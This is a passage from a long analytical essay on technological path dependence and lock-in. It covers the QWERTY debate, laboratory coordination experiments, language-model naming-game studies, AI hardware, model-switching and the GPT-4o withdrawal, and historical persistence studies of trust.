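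The selection of markets is a more serious problem. Puffert lists three conditions for path dependence that David set out in the 1980s: parts that must work together, increasing returns from using a common technique, and investments that are hard to reverse. Software buyers who replace their programs every three years hardly meet the third condition. A software company can also make almost unlimited copies of its program, so a new leader can supply everyone who wants to switch. Railways and power stations are not replaced so often or copied so easily, so the results for software are weak evidence of how quickly such industries would correct a mistake.

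The study also treated PC and Macintosh programs as separate markets, which left out competition between the two platforms. It counted the move from DOS to Windows as a change of leader, although Microsoft owned both and Windows could run DOS programs. In *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) expected network effects to be strongest among operating systems, because software developers write for the system that most people use. Microsoft's DOS and Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than their rivals. Ratchford's example is good evidence that a platform can stay dominant for a long time, but DOS and Windows may still have been as good as their rivals.

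### The products nobody developed

Ratchford also pointed out that a company may abandon a better product because it expects to lose to an established network. Such a product has no reviews or market share, so no study of products on sale can include it. Tellis and colleagues answered that some products entered their markets with worse quality than their rivals and improved later. This shows that companies sometimes took the risk, but not how many better products were abandoned before launch.

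The same difficulty affects whole technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the argument that electric cars might have become better than petrol cars if companies had spent the twentieth century improving them. They call this "hypothetical path dependence" and complain that nobody can give a real example of it or disprove it. They are right that electric cars cannot count as a documented case of lock-in. But if nobody can observe how good a neglected technology would have become, the lack of documented cases is not evidence that such lock-in is rare.

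Sometimes a neglected alternative survives elsewhere, as lithium-ion batteries did in portable electronics and heavy-water reactors did in Canada. These cases give some idea of where an abandoned path might have led. But they are also a selected group, because a neglected technology that found no other use would have left nothing to examine.

David adds that the largest losses are likely to be the hardest to measure. When much of the economy has been built around a technology, researchers cannot compare it with its rival in isolation, because the surrounding roads, skills and laws would also have been different if the rival had been adopted. To estimate the loss, they would have to model an entire alternative history.

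David's objection to judging QWERTY by how well it works today applies to other technologies too. He wants economists to add up the costs over a technology's whole history. Suppose that a poor standard costs its users 10 in the first year, and that they spend 3 a year on repairs that reduce this loss by 1 each year. After ten years the loss has gone, and someone who compares the standard with its old rival will find no difference. But by then the users have lost 55 and spent another 30 on repairs.

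David's own example of the costs of lock-in was the repair of software before the year 2000, which he expected to cost roughly $300 billion. McCloskey thought this was small compared with what India could gain from better education and other reforms. David replied that it about equalled all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade. Both comparisons are fair, since the sum was large but only around one per cent of a year's world output. The $300 billion is also an upper limit on the avoidable loss, because storing years as two digits had saved money when computer memory was expensive.

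### Who has to prove what?

Liebowitz and Margolis want anyone who alleges a market failure to identify a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs, including those of running the policy. David, as in the dispute over QWERTY, puts the burden of proof on those who say the market chose well. A government that plans to replace a standard should meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because a bad intervention could also last for decades. An economist who says that existing technologies must be near the best possible also needs evidence, and their survival does not provide it.

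Inefficiency was never David's main concern. Two standards may serve users equally well but enrich different companies and make different skills valuable, so the order of events that decided between them is worth explaining even if society as a whole lost nothing. To establish this kind of path dependence, he asks for evidence that several stable paths were available, and that whoever decided between them did not have the later consequences in mind. Many more cases can pass this test than can pass the sceptics' test.

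The sample of famous cases is biased in both directions. Economists picked QWERTY, Betamax and light-water reactors because the wrong technology seemed to have won, so these cases should include more real errors than a random sample would. Even so, closer inspection doesn't support most of the claims of error, which is fairly strong evidence that large, obvious errors between developed rivals are uncommon. The sample provides almost no evidence about alternatives that nobody developed, because those could not become famous cases.

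### How often it happens

Outcomes that could have gone differently are probably common when each adoption makes further adoption more attractive and the rival technologies are of similar quality. Regions with similar railways ended up with different gauges, and small differences in timing or strategy could plausibly have changed the result in several other markets. No study has sampled technologies in a way that would let us estimate a percentage.

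Slow change is common too. Even in software, where switching was relatively easy, a better product often took two to five years to overtake the leader. Where equipment lasts for decades and its owners have to switch together, the delay can exceed a human lifetime. Some of this delay is sensible, because people are using up what they have already paid for or waiting for the old product's next version.

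The sceptics seem to be right that, in private markets, lock-in has rarely caused large losses that people could have recognised and avoided at the time, at least among technologies that were developed far enough to compete. Their evidence does not cover technologies that never got that far or choices made by governments, and nobody has a defensible estimate of how often the worse option won in those cases.

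## What do controlled experiments add to the case histories?

Experimenters can run the same contest many times with similar people and see whether it always ends the same way, whereas VHS and Betamax competed only once. They can also decide in advance which option is better, or measure it by asking people who cannot see what others chose. The case histories usually offer poor evidence about whether the outcome could have been different and which option was better.

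### Eight charts for the same songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website, Music Lab, and offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors. Visitors could play a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Downloads by visitors who saw no counts gave a separate measure of how much people liked each song.

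The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most popular at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song in the first version and almost 50% in the second. Inequality between songs, on a scale from 0 (all songs do equally well) to 1, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds in the first version and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. It was only 0.19 among people in the second version who saw no download counts.

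A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than chance alone would explain. Because each world had the same songs and similar visitors, this variation is direct evidence of contingency. The results are also evidence that contingency has limits, since early luck seldom overcame a large difference in appeal. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result could happen.

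### Do early mistakes correct themselves?

A worse option can keep its lead only if each new group of people chooses it at least as often as earlier groups did. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose the worse option, A, on their own, but 95% of the first group choose it. If A's popularity pulls the next group halfway from 15% to 95%, 55% of them choose A, which is still a majority but lowers its overall share to 75%. The following group therefore feels less pressure to choose A, and the better option, B, eventually takes the lead.

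Van de Rijt found this pattern in six earlier studies, including Music Lab. For Music Lab, he split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking by people who saw no download counts. When the songs were in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half, about as high as it could be given the number of downloads. When the most popular songs were at the top, it rose only to 0.66, against a possible 0.75, and in one world it fell. Salganik and Watts had concluded that a longer experiment would have changed little, but they were measuring differences in the songs' market shares, which can persist while the ranking improves.

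In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the song chart partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs that looked popular then became more popular. But van de Rijt found that whenever a worse song had swapped counts with a better one, the better song narrowed the gap afterwards. Among the later visitors, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other.

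Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see how the process ended. About 5,000 people chose between seven pairs of options, including wallpapers, pieces of music and imaginary election candidates. Without information about popularity, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each pair, called the "worse" option here. Other participants saw invented counts that gave the worse option about 93% of previous choices. The first hundred of them chose it roughly half the time, and the better option ended up ahead in all seven pairs.

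The invented lead was only about a hundred choices, so a few hundred real ones could outweigh it. A lead of a million would have misled people for much longer. Lock-in did occur in two of the seven pairs when participants could see only what two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the website recorded that choice again. Restricting what people could find therefore preserved a bad choice more effectively than telling them it was popular.

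Copying can also be enough to cause lock-in when the options are close in quality. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) found that people respond when an option is just ahead, and that a group can lock in if this response is stronger than the effect of the quality difference. The group then doesn't lose much if it ends up with the worse option.

None of these experiments tests a network effect. A song sounds the same however many people have downloaded it, whereas a video format becomes more useful when shops stock more films for it. Van de Rijt excludes products with network effects from his conclusion and names technologies with increasing returns as a case where people may be unable to leave the majority.

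### A laboratory test of the QWERTY story

The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan included a network effect in their experiment, *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, they put eighty people into markets of four. For the first five of fifteen periods, only one platform was available, usually the worse of two. Players then chose between the two platforms in each remaining period. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the result that none of sixty markets got stuck on the worse platform. Even when the better platform charged a higher fee, it reached 90% of the market after four periods.

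The payoffs in Heggedal and Helland's *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014) help to explain why escape was so easy. Each market had four players, two of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. In one version, each player earned 7 points a period if all four used the worse platform and 9 if all four used the better one. A player who moved alone earned 1, but would make up the 6 points lost in three periods if the whole group then moved. A buyer and a seller who moved together lost nothing, since each still earned 7.

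The players also knew the payoffs, and the opening of the second platform gave them a natural time to move. The southern American railways, by contrast, had to negotiate a date before they could change their gauge.

Bozzo (2009) objected on an economics blog that the payoffs did not represent the increasing returns that David and Arthur had described. Players gained when someone of the other type joined their platform but lost when someone of their own type joined, just as a shop loses business when a competitor opens next door. Bozzo thought that payoffs closer to Arthur's would easily produce lock-in. In Arthur's table, for example, technology B becomes the better choice only after many people have adopted it. The experiment is good evidence that a head start alone need not lock in a small group, but it did not reproduce the conditions under which Arthur expected lock-in.

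Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got nearly the same result. They then raised one payoff from 13 points to 24, before the fee. A player earned it by being on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no one else of their own type. It was still best for everyone to meet on the better platform, but in one version that platform's share stayed below 30% over the last ten periods.

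The groups didn't settle on the worse platform either. In the last of the three markets each student played, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say this is not a QWERTY outcome. They did find that players chose the better platform less often when the worse one had come first. The difference was about 11 percentage points under the new payoffs and about 9 under the original ones, though the second estimate is less certain.

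In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) again found that markets moved to the more efficient platform, even where theory allowed both to survive. But Heggedal and Helland point out that the better platform kept only 50% to 60% of the market when the worse one was the safer choice for someone unsure what the others would do.

### When groups do get stuck

Heggedal and Helland acknowledge that players in other coordination games often reach a poor outcome. In a stag hunt, each player chooses between a modest, certain payoff and a joint project that pays more only if enough others join. Everyone would be better off if all joined, but a player who doubts that the others will join has good reason to take the certain payoff.

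A large group can stay put even when its members trust one another as much as those of a small group that moves. Suppose each player earns 7 by staying, and by moving earns 9 if everyone else moves and 1 otherwise. Moving is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others move is at least 75%. If each of them is 95% likely to move, that chance is 86% in a group of four but only 49% in a group of fifteen. In Hossain and Morgan's game, by contrast, two people could move together without loss, so nobody had to be sure that all the others would move.

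What people know about each other also matters. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni and colleagues gradually changed a group's preferences so that an old norm became worse for its members, but anyone who broke it alone still lost out. Harmful norms often persisted, though groups were more likely to abandon them when members had a common understanding of the benefits of change. Knowing that an alternative is better may not be enough, because each person also needs to know that the others know it.

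### How many people does it take to overturn a convention?

A group can also abandon a convention because some members refuse to follow it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired the members of a group at random, and both partners typed a name for a face they saw in a picture. They each gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten if they did not. Each group soon agreed on a name. People working for the researchers then began to type the same alternative name in every round.

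In five groups, the people promoting the new name made up less than 25% of the total, and they failed to establish it. By the end, only 6% of the other participants on average were using it. In the other five groups, the promoters made up between 25% and 31% of the total, and between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra promoter made the difference between failure and success.

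A simple model explains why the change is so sudden. Each person remembers the last twelve names they heard and uses the most common one. If 25% of the group always says the new name, a typical person remembers hearing it three times. But by chance, about one person in seventy will have heard it at least seven times and will start saying it too, which makes others more likely to hear it. If the minority is only 15%, about one person in 1,500 switches this way, and most of them soon switch back.

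The threshold depends on these assumptions. In Centola and colleagues' supplementary materials, it rises to about 40% if people remember a hundred interactions, and falls below 10% if they value the new convention twice as much as the old. The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Applying it to market share is particularly unsafe, because the minority in the experiment kept using the new name even though it seldom matched their partners' choice, whereas a customer with an unpopular machine may give up. A company can in effect pay for a committed minority by selling to its first customers below cost.

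### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the people with copies of a large language model. In most trials, 24 copies chose from ten letters. Each copy had a record of its last five interactions and gained points for matching its partner's choice. The study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each model's population agreed on one letter, usually within fifteen rounds.

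Some letters won much more often than others, even when the copies had shown no preference at the start. The bias appeared as they accumulated memories. In one two-letter test, a copy that had failed to match twice chose M 85% of the time, but a copy with the same history and the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated runs showed that the model was biased towards M, whereas someone who saw only one run might have attributed M's win to luck. A committed minority could overturn a convention, but it had to be larger when the model was biased towards that convention.

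Two studies have extended this work. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested populations of 100 to 10,000 copies and found that the larger the population, the less luck influenced whether a committed minority succeeded. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, put twelve openly available models through the naming game and four other experiments previously run on people. In a game about paying into a shared fund, eight of eleven models began with contributions close to people's, but none matched people's contributions by the end.

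Bin Tareaf also showed that a naming game can easily give misleading results if every copy sees the names in the same order, because the population can then agree without much negotiation. When each copy saw them in a different order, as in Ashery and colleagues' design, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Critics have also suggested that models may be repeating published experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf concludes that the finding that conventions form is robust, but the other results are only exploratory. These results are therefore evidence about populations of particular models, and a poor substitute for experiments on people.

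### From the laboratory to an industry

Participants in all of these experiments could switch almost freely. A player could change platform every period, and someone who had typed one name for an hour could type another at once. By contrast, a railway that changes its gauge has to move its track and alter its trains. When participants who can switch freely abandon a worse option, we can infer little about how soon companies with thirty-year-old equipment would do the same. A correction that takes a few hundred choices on a website could take decades in an industry where each buyer chooses once every ten years.

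The experiments also leave out several ways of escaping lock-in. Their platforms had no owners who could cut prices, build converters or persuade a large customer to move first, as JVC did with VHS. A better technology also couldn't arrive from outside, as lithium-ion batteries did. So a group that got stuck in the laboratory might have escaped in a real market.

The effect of the low stakes is harder to judge. People with a factory at risk might study the alternatives more carefully than people playing for ten cents, but they might also be more afraid to move first. The experiments also hold quality fixed, although in an industry it depends partly on which product sells. An experiment could include purchases that last, owners who compete for buyers and products that improve with use, but it would still have to represent decades in a single afternoon.

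## Is the AI industry locked into its present technology?

The AI industry relies on expensive, specialised equipment, but a customer can replace its products in an afternoon. Nearly all AI software runs best on one company's chips, and most language models share one basic design, the transformer. Yet the most popular model usually holds that position for only a few months. The four tests for inefficient lock-in therefore give different results for the chips, the design, the models and the products that companies build around them.

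### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but the field did not widely accept deep neural networks until about three decades after their invention. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers worked on programs made of logical rules, which suited the computers and programming languages of the time.

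Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but it has to fetch its numbers from memory through a narrow channel. A graphics processor, or GPU, does many simple multiplications at once. Engineers developed GPUs for games and films, and in the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

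Economists can rarely observe how good a neglected technology would have become, but neural networks are an exception because they later overtook their rival. Even so, neglecting them was probably not a remediable error. Some researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks needed computers that did many things in parallel, but without a consumer market, specialised chips cost too much to keep improving. The money eventually came from outside the field, from video game players who paid for the development of GPUs, much as buyers of portable electronics paid for the batteries that later revived the electric car.

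Hooker worried that chips designed for today's neural networks would make it harder to switch to a different approach. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred methods that were sure to stay in use. She cited capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips (TPUs). But capsule networks might have failed on any hardware, and Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her warning to language models and suggests that chips tuned to transformers could hold back text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it.

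### Is the transformer locked in?

The transformer is a plausible winner of the hardware lottery. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compares each token with those before it, a step called attention. During training, a GPU can make all these comparisons at once. The older recurrent networks read one token at a time and carried a summary forward, which left much of a GPU idle.

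Attention requires much more computation for long texts. A text of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs to compare, and one of 10,000 tokens contains about 50 million. The model also has to store information about every earlier token. In one configuration from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), this takes 512 mebibytes of memory for each standard attention layer at 32,000 tokens. A modern recurrent layer needs about one mebibyte, however long the text is. But it stores only a summary of fixed size, which cannot preserve every detail, so recurrent models are worse at copying or recalling exact passages.

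Developers now often combine the two. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Chinese company Alibaba, classifies 58 model releases by design. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 mixed different mechanisms, but 9 of 25 did in 2024 and 2025, as did 17 of 27 in the first nine months of 2026. These figures overstate the move away from the transformer, because some of the mixed models only combine two kinds of attention. The survey's list of eleven leading models that anyone can download is more informative. Five of them, including the largest, Kimi K3, use recurrent layers for about three quarters of their depth. All eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues chose the releases themselves and relied on published designs, so none of this measures market share.

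Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, provide the best evidence that the mixed design is better. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in their transformer, Olmo 3, with recurrent ones and trained the resulting hybrid on up to six trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens, and it trained about as fast on the same kind of hardware. On a test of recall from long texts, it scored 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9, though part of that gain came from a different method of extending the model to long texts. With the original method, the hybrid scored 76.9.

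The comparison was close but not perfect, because the team also changed a few training settings. The hybrid was worse at writing code after the main stage of training, although it caught up later. Both models had seven billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Merrill and colleagues also ran smaller, fully controlled experiments, which favoured the hybrid too.

So a design that is probably better than the pure transformer has appeared, and developers started to adopt it within a few years. Switching is fairly cheap because they train new models regularly anyway and can change the design each time. The Chinese company MiniMax moved from a recurrent hybrid to ordinary attention and then to a third design. Researchers can also convert a finished transformer into a hybrid by replacing some layers and training it a little more, which saves part of the original investment. The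 transformer is dominant, but on this evidence the industry is not locked in to it.

The chips may still have determined which rivals could compete. Recurrent models became competitive after researchers reworked them for parallel hardware. Mamba-2, for example, expresses its recurrence as multiplications of blocks of numbers, which is what GPUs do best. Hybrids could therefore spread even if the industry is locked in at a deeper level, to methods built on this kind of arithmetic. A method that GPUs run badly would not appear among the leading models, however good it might have been on chips designed for it.

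### Nvidia's software and its rivals' chips

Most AI developers use Nvidia GPUs and program them through CUDA, Nvidia's collection of programming tools and ready-made routines. Code written for CUDA does not run directly on other companies' chips. Many developers never use CUDA directly, because they write in PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls CUDA for them. Nvidia's chips were already standard in AI research when Meta developed PyTorch in 2016, so Meta built many of PyTorch's functions around them. The Chinese news report *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位* (杨, 2026) cites an estimate that 85% of AI applications use PyTorch.

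This creates a network effect like the one between video recorders and films. Developers write for Nvidia's chips because most customers have them, and customers buy the chips because most software works on them. A company that wants to switch to other chips has to replace the routines that depend on CUDA, check that the results are still correct and make the program run fast again.

Google shows that a large company can avoid this. It has trained and run large models on its TPUs for years, but mainly with its own toolkits, TensorFlow and JAX (PyTorchKR, *TorchTPU를 소개합니다*, 2026). An outside developer who used PyTorch therefore had to change toolkits as well as chips. In October 2026, Google published the code of TorchTPU, developed with Meta, which runs PyTorch programs on TPUs. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, promises easy migration and competitive speed. Some models may still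 need to be redesigned or given custom routines to get the most from the chips (EconoTimes, *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips*, 2026). Amazon released a similar tool for its Trainium chips in the same week. It is also contributing code meant to make PyTorch less dependent on Nvidia.

These tools are converters. Borland used the same strategy when it made Quattro compatible with Lotus 1-2-3. Google has also released AI agents that help developers move programs to TPUs and fix the resulting errors. Suppose that rewriting a program costs $500,000 and that the rival chip would cut a company's computing bill by 20%. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing would recover the cost in three months. One that spends $250,000 would need ten years, so it stays with Nvidia. If AI agents reduced the cost of rewriting to $50,000, the smaller company would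 need only one year.

That example is not an estimate. The existence of a migration tool does not show how much work it saves, and the promises of easy migration come from companies that want to sell or rent out their chips. The clearest sign of movement so far is the first sale of TPUs to outside customers, described in Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. But Meta developed PyTorch and has engineers who can adapt it, so its decision is weak evidence of what an ordinary company would do. 杨 doubts that developers will abandon Nvidia simply because moving has become easier.

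Nvidia's position passes the tests of contingency and self-reinforcement. Its chips became the standard for AI through a market for games, and the software written for them has kept them the standard. It is much less clear that a better chip has lost to them. Google says its TPUs have advantages in speed, energy use and cost because it designed them only for machine learning, but Google is selling the product it describes, and the best chip may differ from one program to another. Chips are therefore the part of the industry with the strongest lock-in, but there is no good evidence yet that this lock-in is inefficient.

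### Do customers switch between models?

A program usually reaches a language model by sending text over the internet and receiving text back, so changing the model can mean changing one line of code. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses use this freedom, with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection.

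On OpenRouter, the ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of all use. In September the same ten had about 30%, and in February none of them existed. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point in 2025. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 also fell about a thousandfold in two years.

This turnover is much faster than in the software markets of the 1980s and 1990s, where a better product often took years to overtake the leader. But some of it came from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' leading models hardly changed. The data cannot show whether customers preferred Anthropic's models for their particular tasks or found it easier to stay with a familiar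 supplier.

The choice of marketplace also affects the results. OpenRouter attracts start-ups and app developers, and its main service is to make switching easy. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still relied on a single model for more than 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting. Since OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, the Azure figures provide little evidence about switching between AI companies.

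Models with freely available weights cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but in December 2025 they accounted for only about a quarter of use on the marketplace OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in quality, or that customers care about privacy, support and reputation. Either explanation is more likely than lock-in through high switching costs, because customers reach both kinds of model through the same connection.

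The market for models therefore fails an early part of the test for lock-in. A model's popularity does not protect it for long, and each customer can leave without waiting for others to do the same.

### Data, workflows and attachment

Switching becomes harder when a company buys a whole system built around a model. Suppose a firm's AI system holds its documents, records which employees may see them, and runs dozens of automated tasks that staff have corrected over two years. Replacing the model inside that system may be easy, but replacing the system means moving the data, rebuilding the tasks and testing everything again. *Up the Stack* argues that AI companies have a strong reason to sell such systems. Selling access to models may become a low-profit business, while enterprise software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because customers find it hard to leave.

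This forecast is based on older software, but the incentive is real. It also explains how a firm could use a new model every few months and still be unable to leave the supplier that stores its data.

People can also become attached to a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Many users protested under the slogan "keep4o", and OpenAI restored the old model for paying users, then withdrew it in February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and begged to be able to choose the earlier model again.

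*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of a personal relationship with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had learned the model's quirks, refined their instructions and built their work around its answers, and one called the sudden removal a huge blow to business. Only 6% of the posts expressed both personal and practical dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment more than a judgement about quality, which does not fit the users who had lost working methods.

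The protest was about more than personal loss. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, 11% concerned the campaign itself and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. All these percentages come from people who chose to post about the withdrawal, so they cannot show how many ChatGPT users felt attached to the model.

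Attachment to a model is a switching cost, since users lose something that a more capable model does not replace, but it did not keep GPT-4o in service. A typist in 1900 could keep her Remington for as long as it worked, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own computers and could end everyone's access on the same day. A company with this much control can end a lock-in that users would never have left by themselves, but it can also remove a product that some of them had good reason to prefer. GPT-4o's temporary return suggests that protest can delay such a decision, at least when the protesters are paying customers.

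### Old code and popular tools

AI could weaken lock-in to old software by making that software cheaper to translate. Many organisations keep programs in outdated languages because rewriting them costs more than maintaining them. Suppose a replacement costs $10 million and saves $1 million a year. If $4 million of the cost is for writing new code, and AI does that part for a quarter of the price, the total falls to $7 million and the organisation recovers it in seven years instead of ten. If AI also halves the cost of working out what the old program does, testing its replacement and moving the data, the total falls to $4 million. AI's effect on this kind of lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether it can help with work other than writing code.

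AI also affects which tools people choose for new programs. Language models learn to code from existing code, most of which uses popular languages and libraries (collections of ready-made functions). *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models systematically prefer certain tools and warned that they may overlook newer ones that are faster, safer or better suited to the task. If programmers accept these choices, the next models will learn from even more code that uses the same tools. A new library would then have to overcome both its lack of users and its absence from the training data.

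The experiments show that models have preferences, the first step in this feedback loop, but not that the loop has already changed which tools the industry uses. A programmer can tell an assistant to use a particular library and give it the documentation, so the bias should matter most when nobody has a strong opinion, as with the small events in Arthur's model.

Cheaper translation and the bias towards popular tools have opposite effects on lock-in, but they mostly affect different technologies. Translation helps organisations leave languages that few programmers still use, and an assistant choosing the new language will tend to pick a common one. Together they could lead organisations to abandon the oldest technologies while making today's most popular ones harder to displace.

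## Do values and institutions persist for centuries?

People keep a keyboard layout because learning a new one takes time, even if they have no opinion about it. They keep a value partly because they believe in it, and they teach it to their children. Evidence about how long values and institutions last is therefore more relevant to value lock-in than evidence about keyboards, and it covers centuries instead of decades. But inferior outcomes are harder to identify. A trial can measure which of two keyboards is faster, whereas people who disagree about a value usually disagree about whether changing it would be an improvement.

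Most of the statistical evidence comes from persistence studies, which link present differences between places to events long ago. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* describes a survey of leading economics and political science journals from 2000 to 2021, which found that 47% of such studies made claims about effects over centuries.

These studies measure differences between places, which can persist even when values change. Suppose that in 1950, 20% of people in one region and 30% in another approved of married women working, and that 80% and 90% do today. The gap is still 10 percentage points, although most people's views have changed. And if every region had held the same view for a thousand years, a persistence study would have no difference to explain. So these studies can detect effects of the past, but they cannot measure how much of a society's outlook is fixed.

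### The slave trade and mistrust in Africa

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, asked whether Africans whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trade are less trusting today. The trade lasted more than 400 years. At first most captives came from wars and large raids, but over time people increasingly tricked or kidnapped those around them. In the 1840s a German missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had seized just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. Under these conditions suspicion was a sensible rule of thumb, and parents may have passed it on to their children.

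A persistence study relates a historical exposure to a modern outcome. One such study compared the number of slaves taken from each ethnic group with how much people said they trusted others in a 2005 survey. Members of the groups that had lost the most people were less trusting of their relatives, neighbours, others in their ethnic group and their local government.

Groups that were already mistrustful may have sold more of their members, or colonial rule may later have harmed the same groups, and either could explain this correlation. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore adjusted statistically for other differences between the groups, such as their prosperity before colonial rule and their contact with Europeans. The estimate hardly changed. They calculated that unmeasured factors would need three to eleven times as much influence as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

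Nunn and Wantchekon also used geography as a natural experiment. Groups near the coast lost more people to the slave trade, and living near the sea should have had little other effect on trust, because these groups had not traded overseas before it began. When Nunn and Wantchekon used only the differences in slave exports predicted by distance from the coast, they got similar results. In Asia and Europe, distance from the coast had no significant relationship with trust.

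Finally, the researchers tested why the effect had lasted. Mistrust might be a belief that people inherit, or a reasonable response to weak courts and dishonest officials. People who move keep their beliefs but come under different courts and officials, so the researchers compared the slave trade's effect on each person's ethnic group with its effect on the place where that person now lived. Both mattered, but the effect through inherited beliefs was at least twice as large as the effect through local conditions.

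Even if all this is right, the mistrust may not be locked in. Nunn and Wantchekon offer two explanations for why it has survived. Mistrustful people may choose weaker institutions, which let others cheat them and so justify the mistrust, and this could continue indefinitely. Alternatively, the effect may be fading slowly. They cite an estimate that 45 years of division left differences between East and West Germans' views of government that would take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. If the effects of longer events take proportionally longer to fade, those of a 400-year slave trade would last roughly another 180 to 360 years. A survey in 2005, about a century after the trade ended, would then still detect them even if the mistrust were not locked in.

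The German comparison is uncertain. *Persistence* (Voth 2020), a survey of the field by an economic historian at the University of Zurich, cites evidence that the future East Germany already had lower church attendance, more working women and more Communist voters than the West before 1945. Communist rule may have preserved an older difference instead of creating a new one.

### Sevilla's review of seven studies

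Jaime Sevilla reviewed the mistrust study and six others as background for *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book by the philosopher William MacAskill about our obligations to later generations. In Sevilla's *Persistence*, the average correlation between historical exposure and modern outcomes was about 0.28, so a place one standard deviation above average in exposure had an outcome about 0.28 standard deviations from average. For estimates based on natural experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect, the average was 0.11. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 would move a typical place from the 50th percentile to the 61st, and an effect of 0.11 would move it to the 54th.

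Both averages are probably too high, because Sevilla chose from each paper the results that had best survived his checks. The causal average also depends almost entirely on two studies, the mistrust study and a study of Italian cities. Pooling gives more weight to precise estimates, and the standard errors in the review imply that these two studies receive about 99% of the weight.

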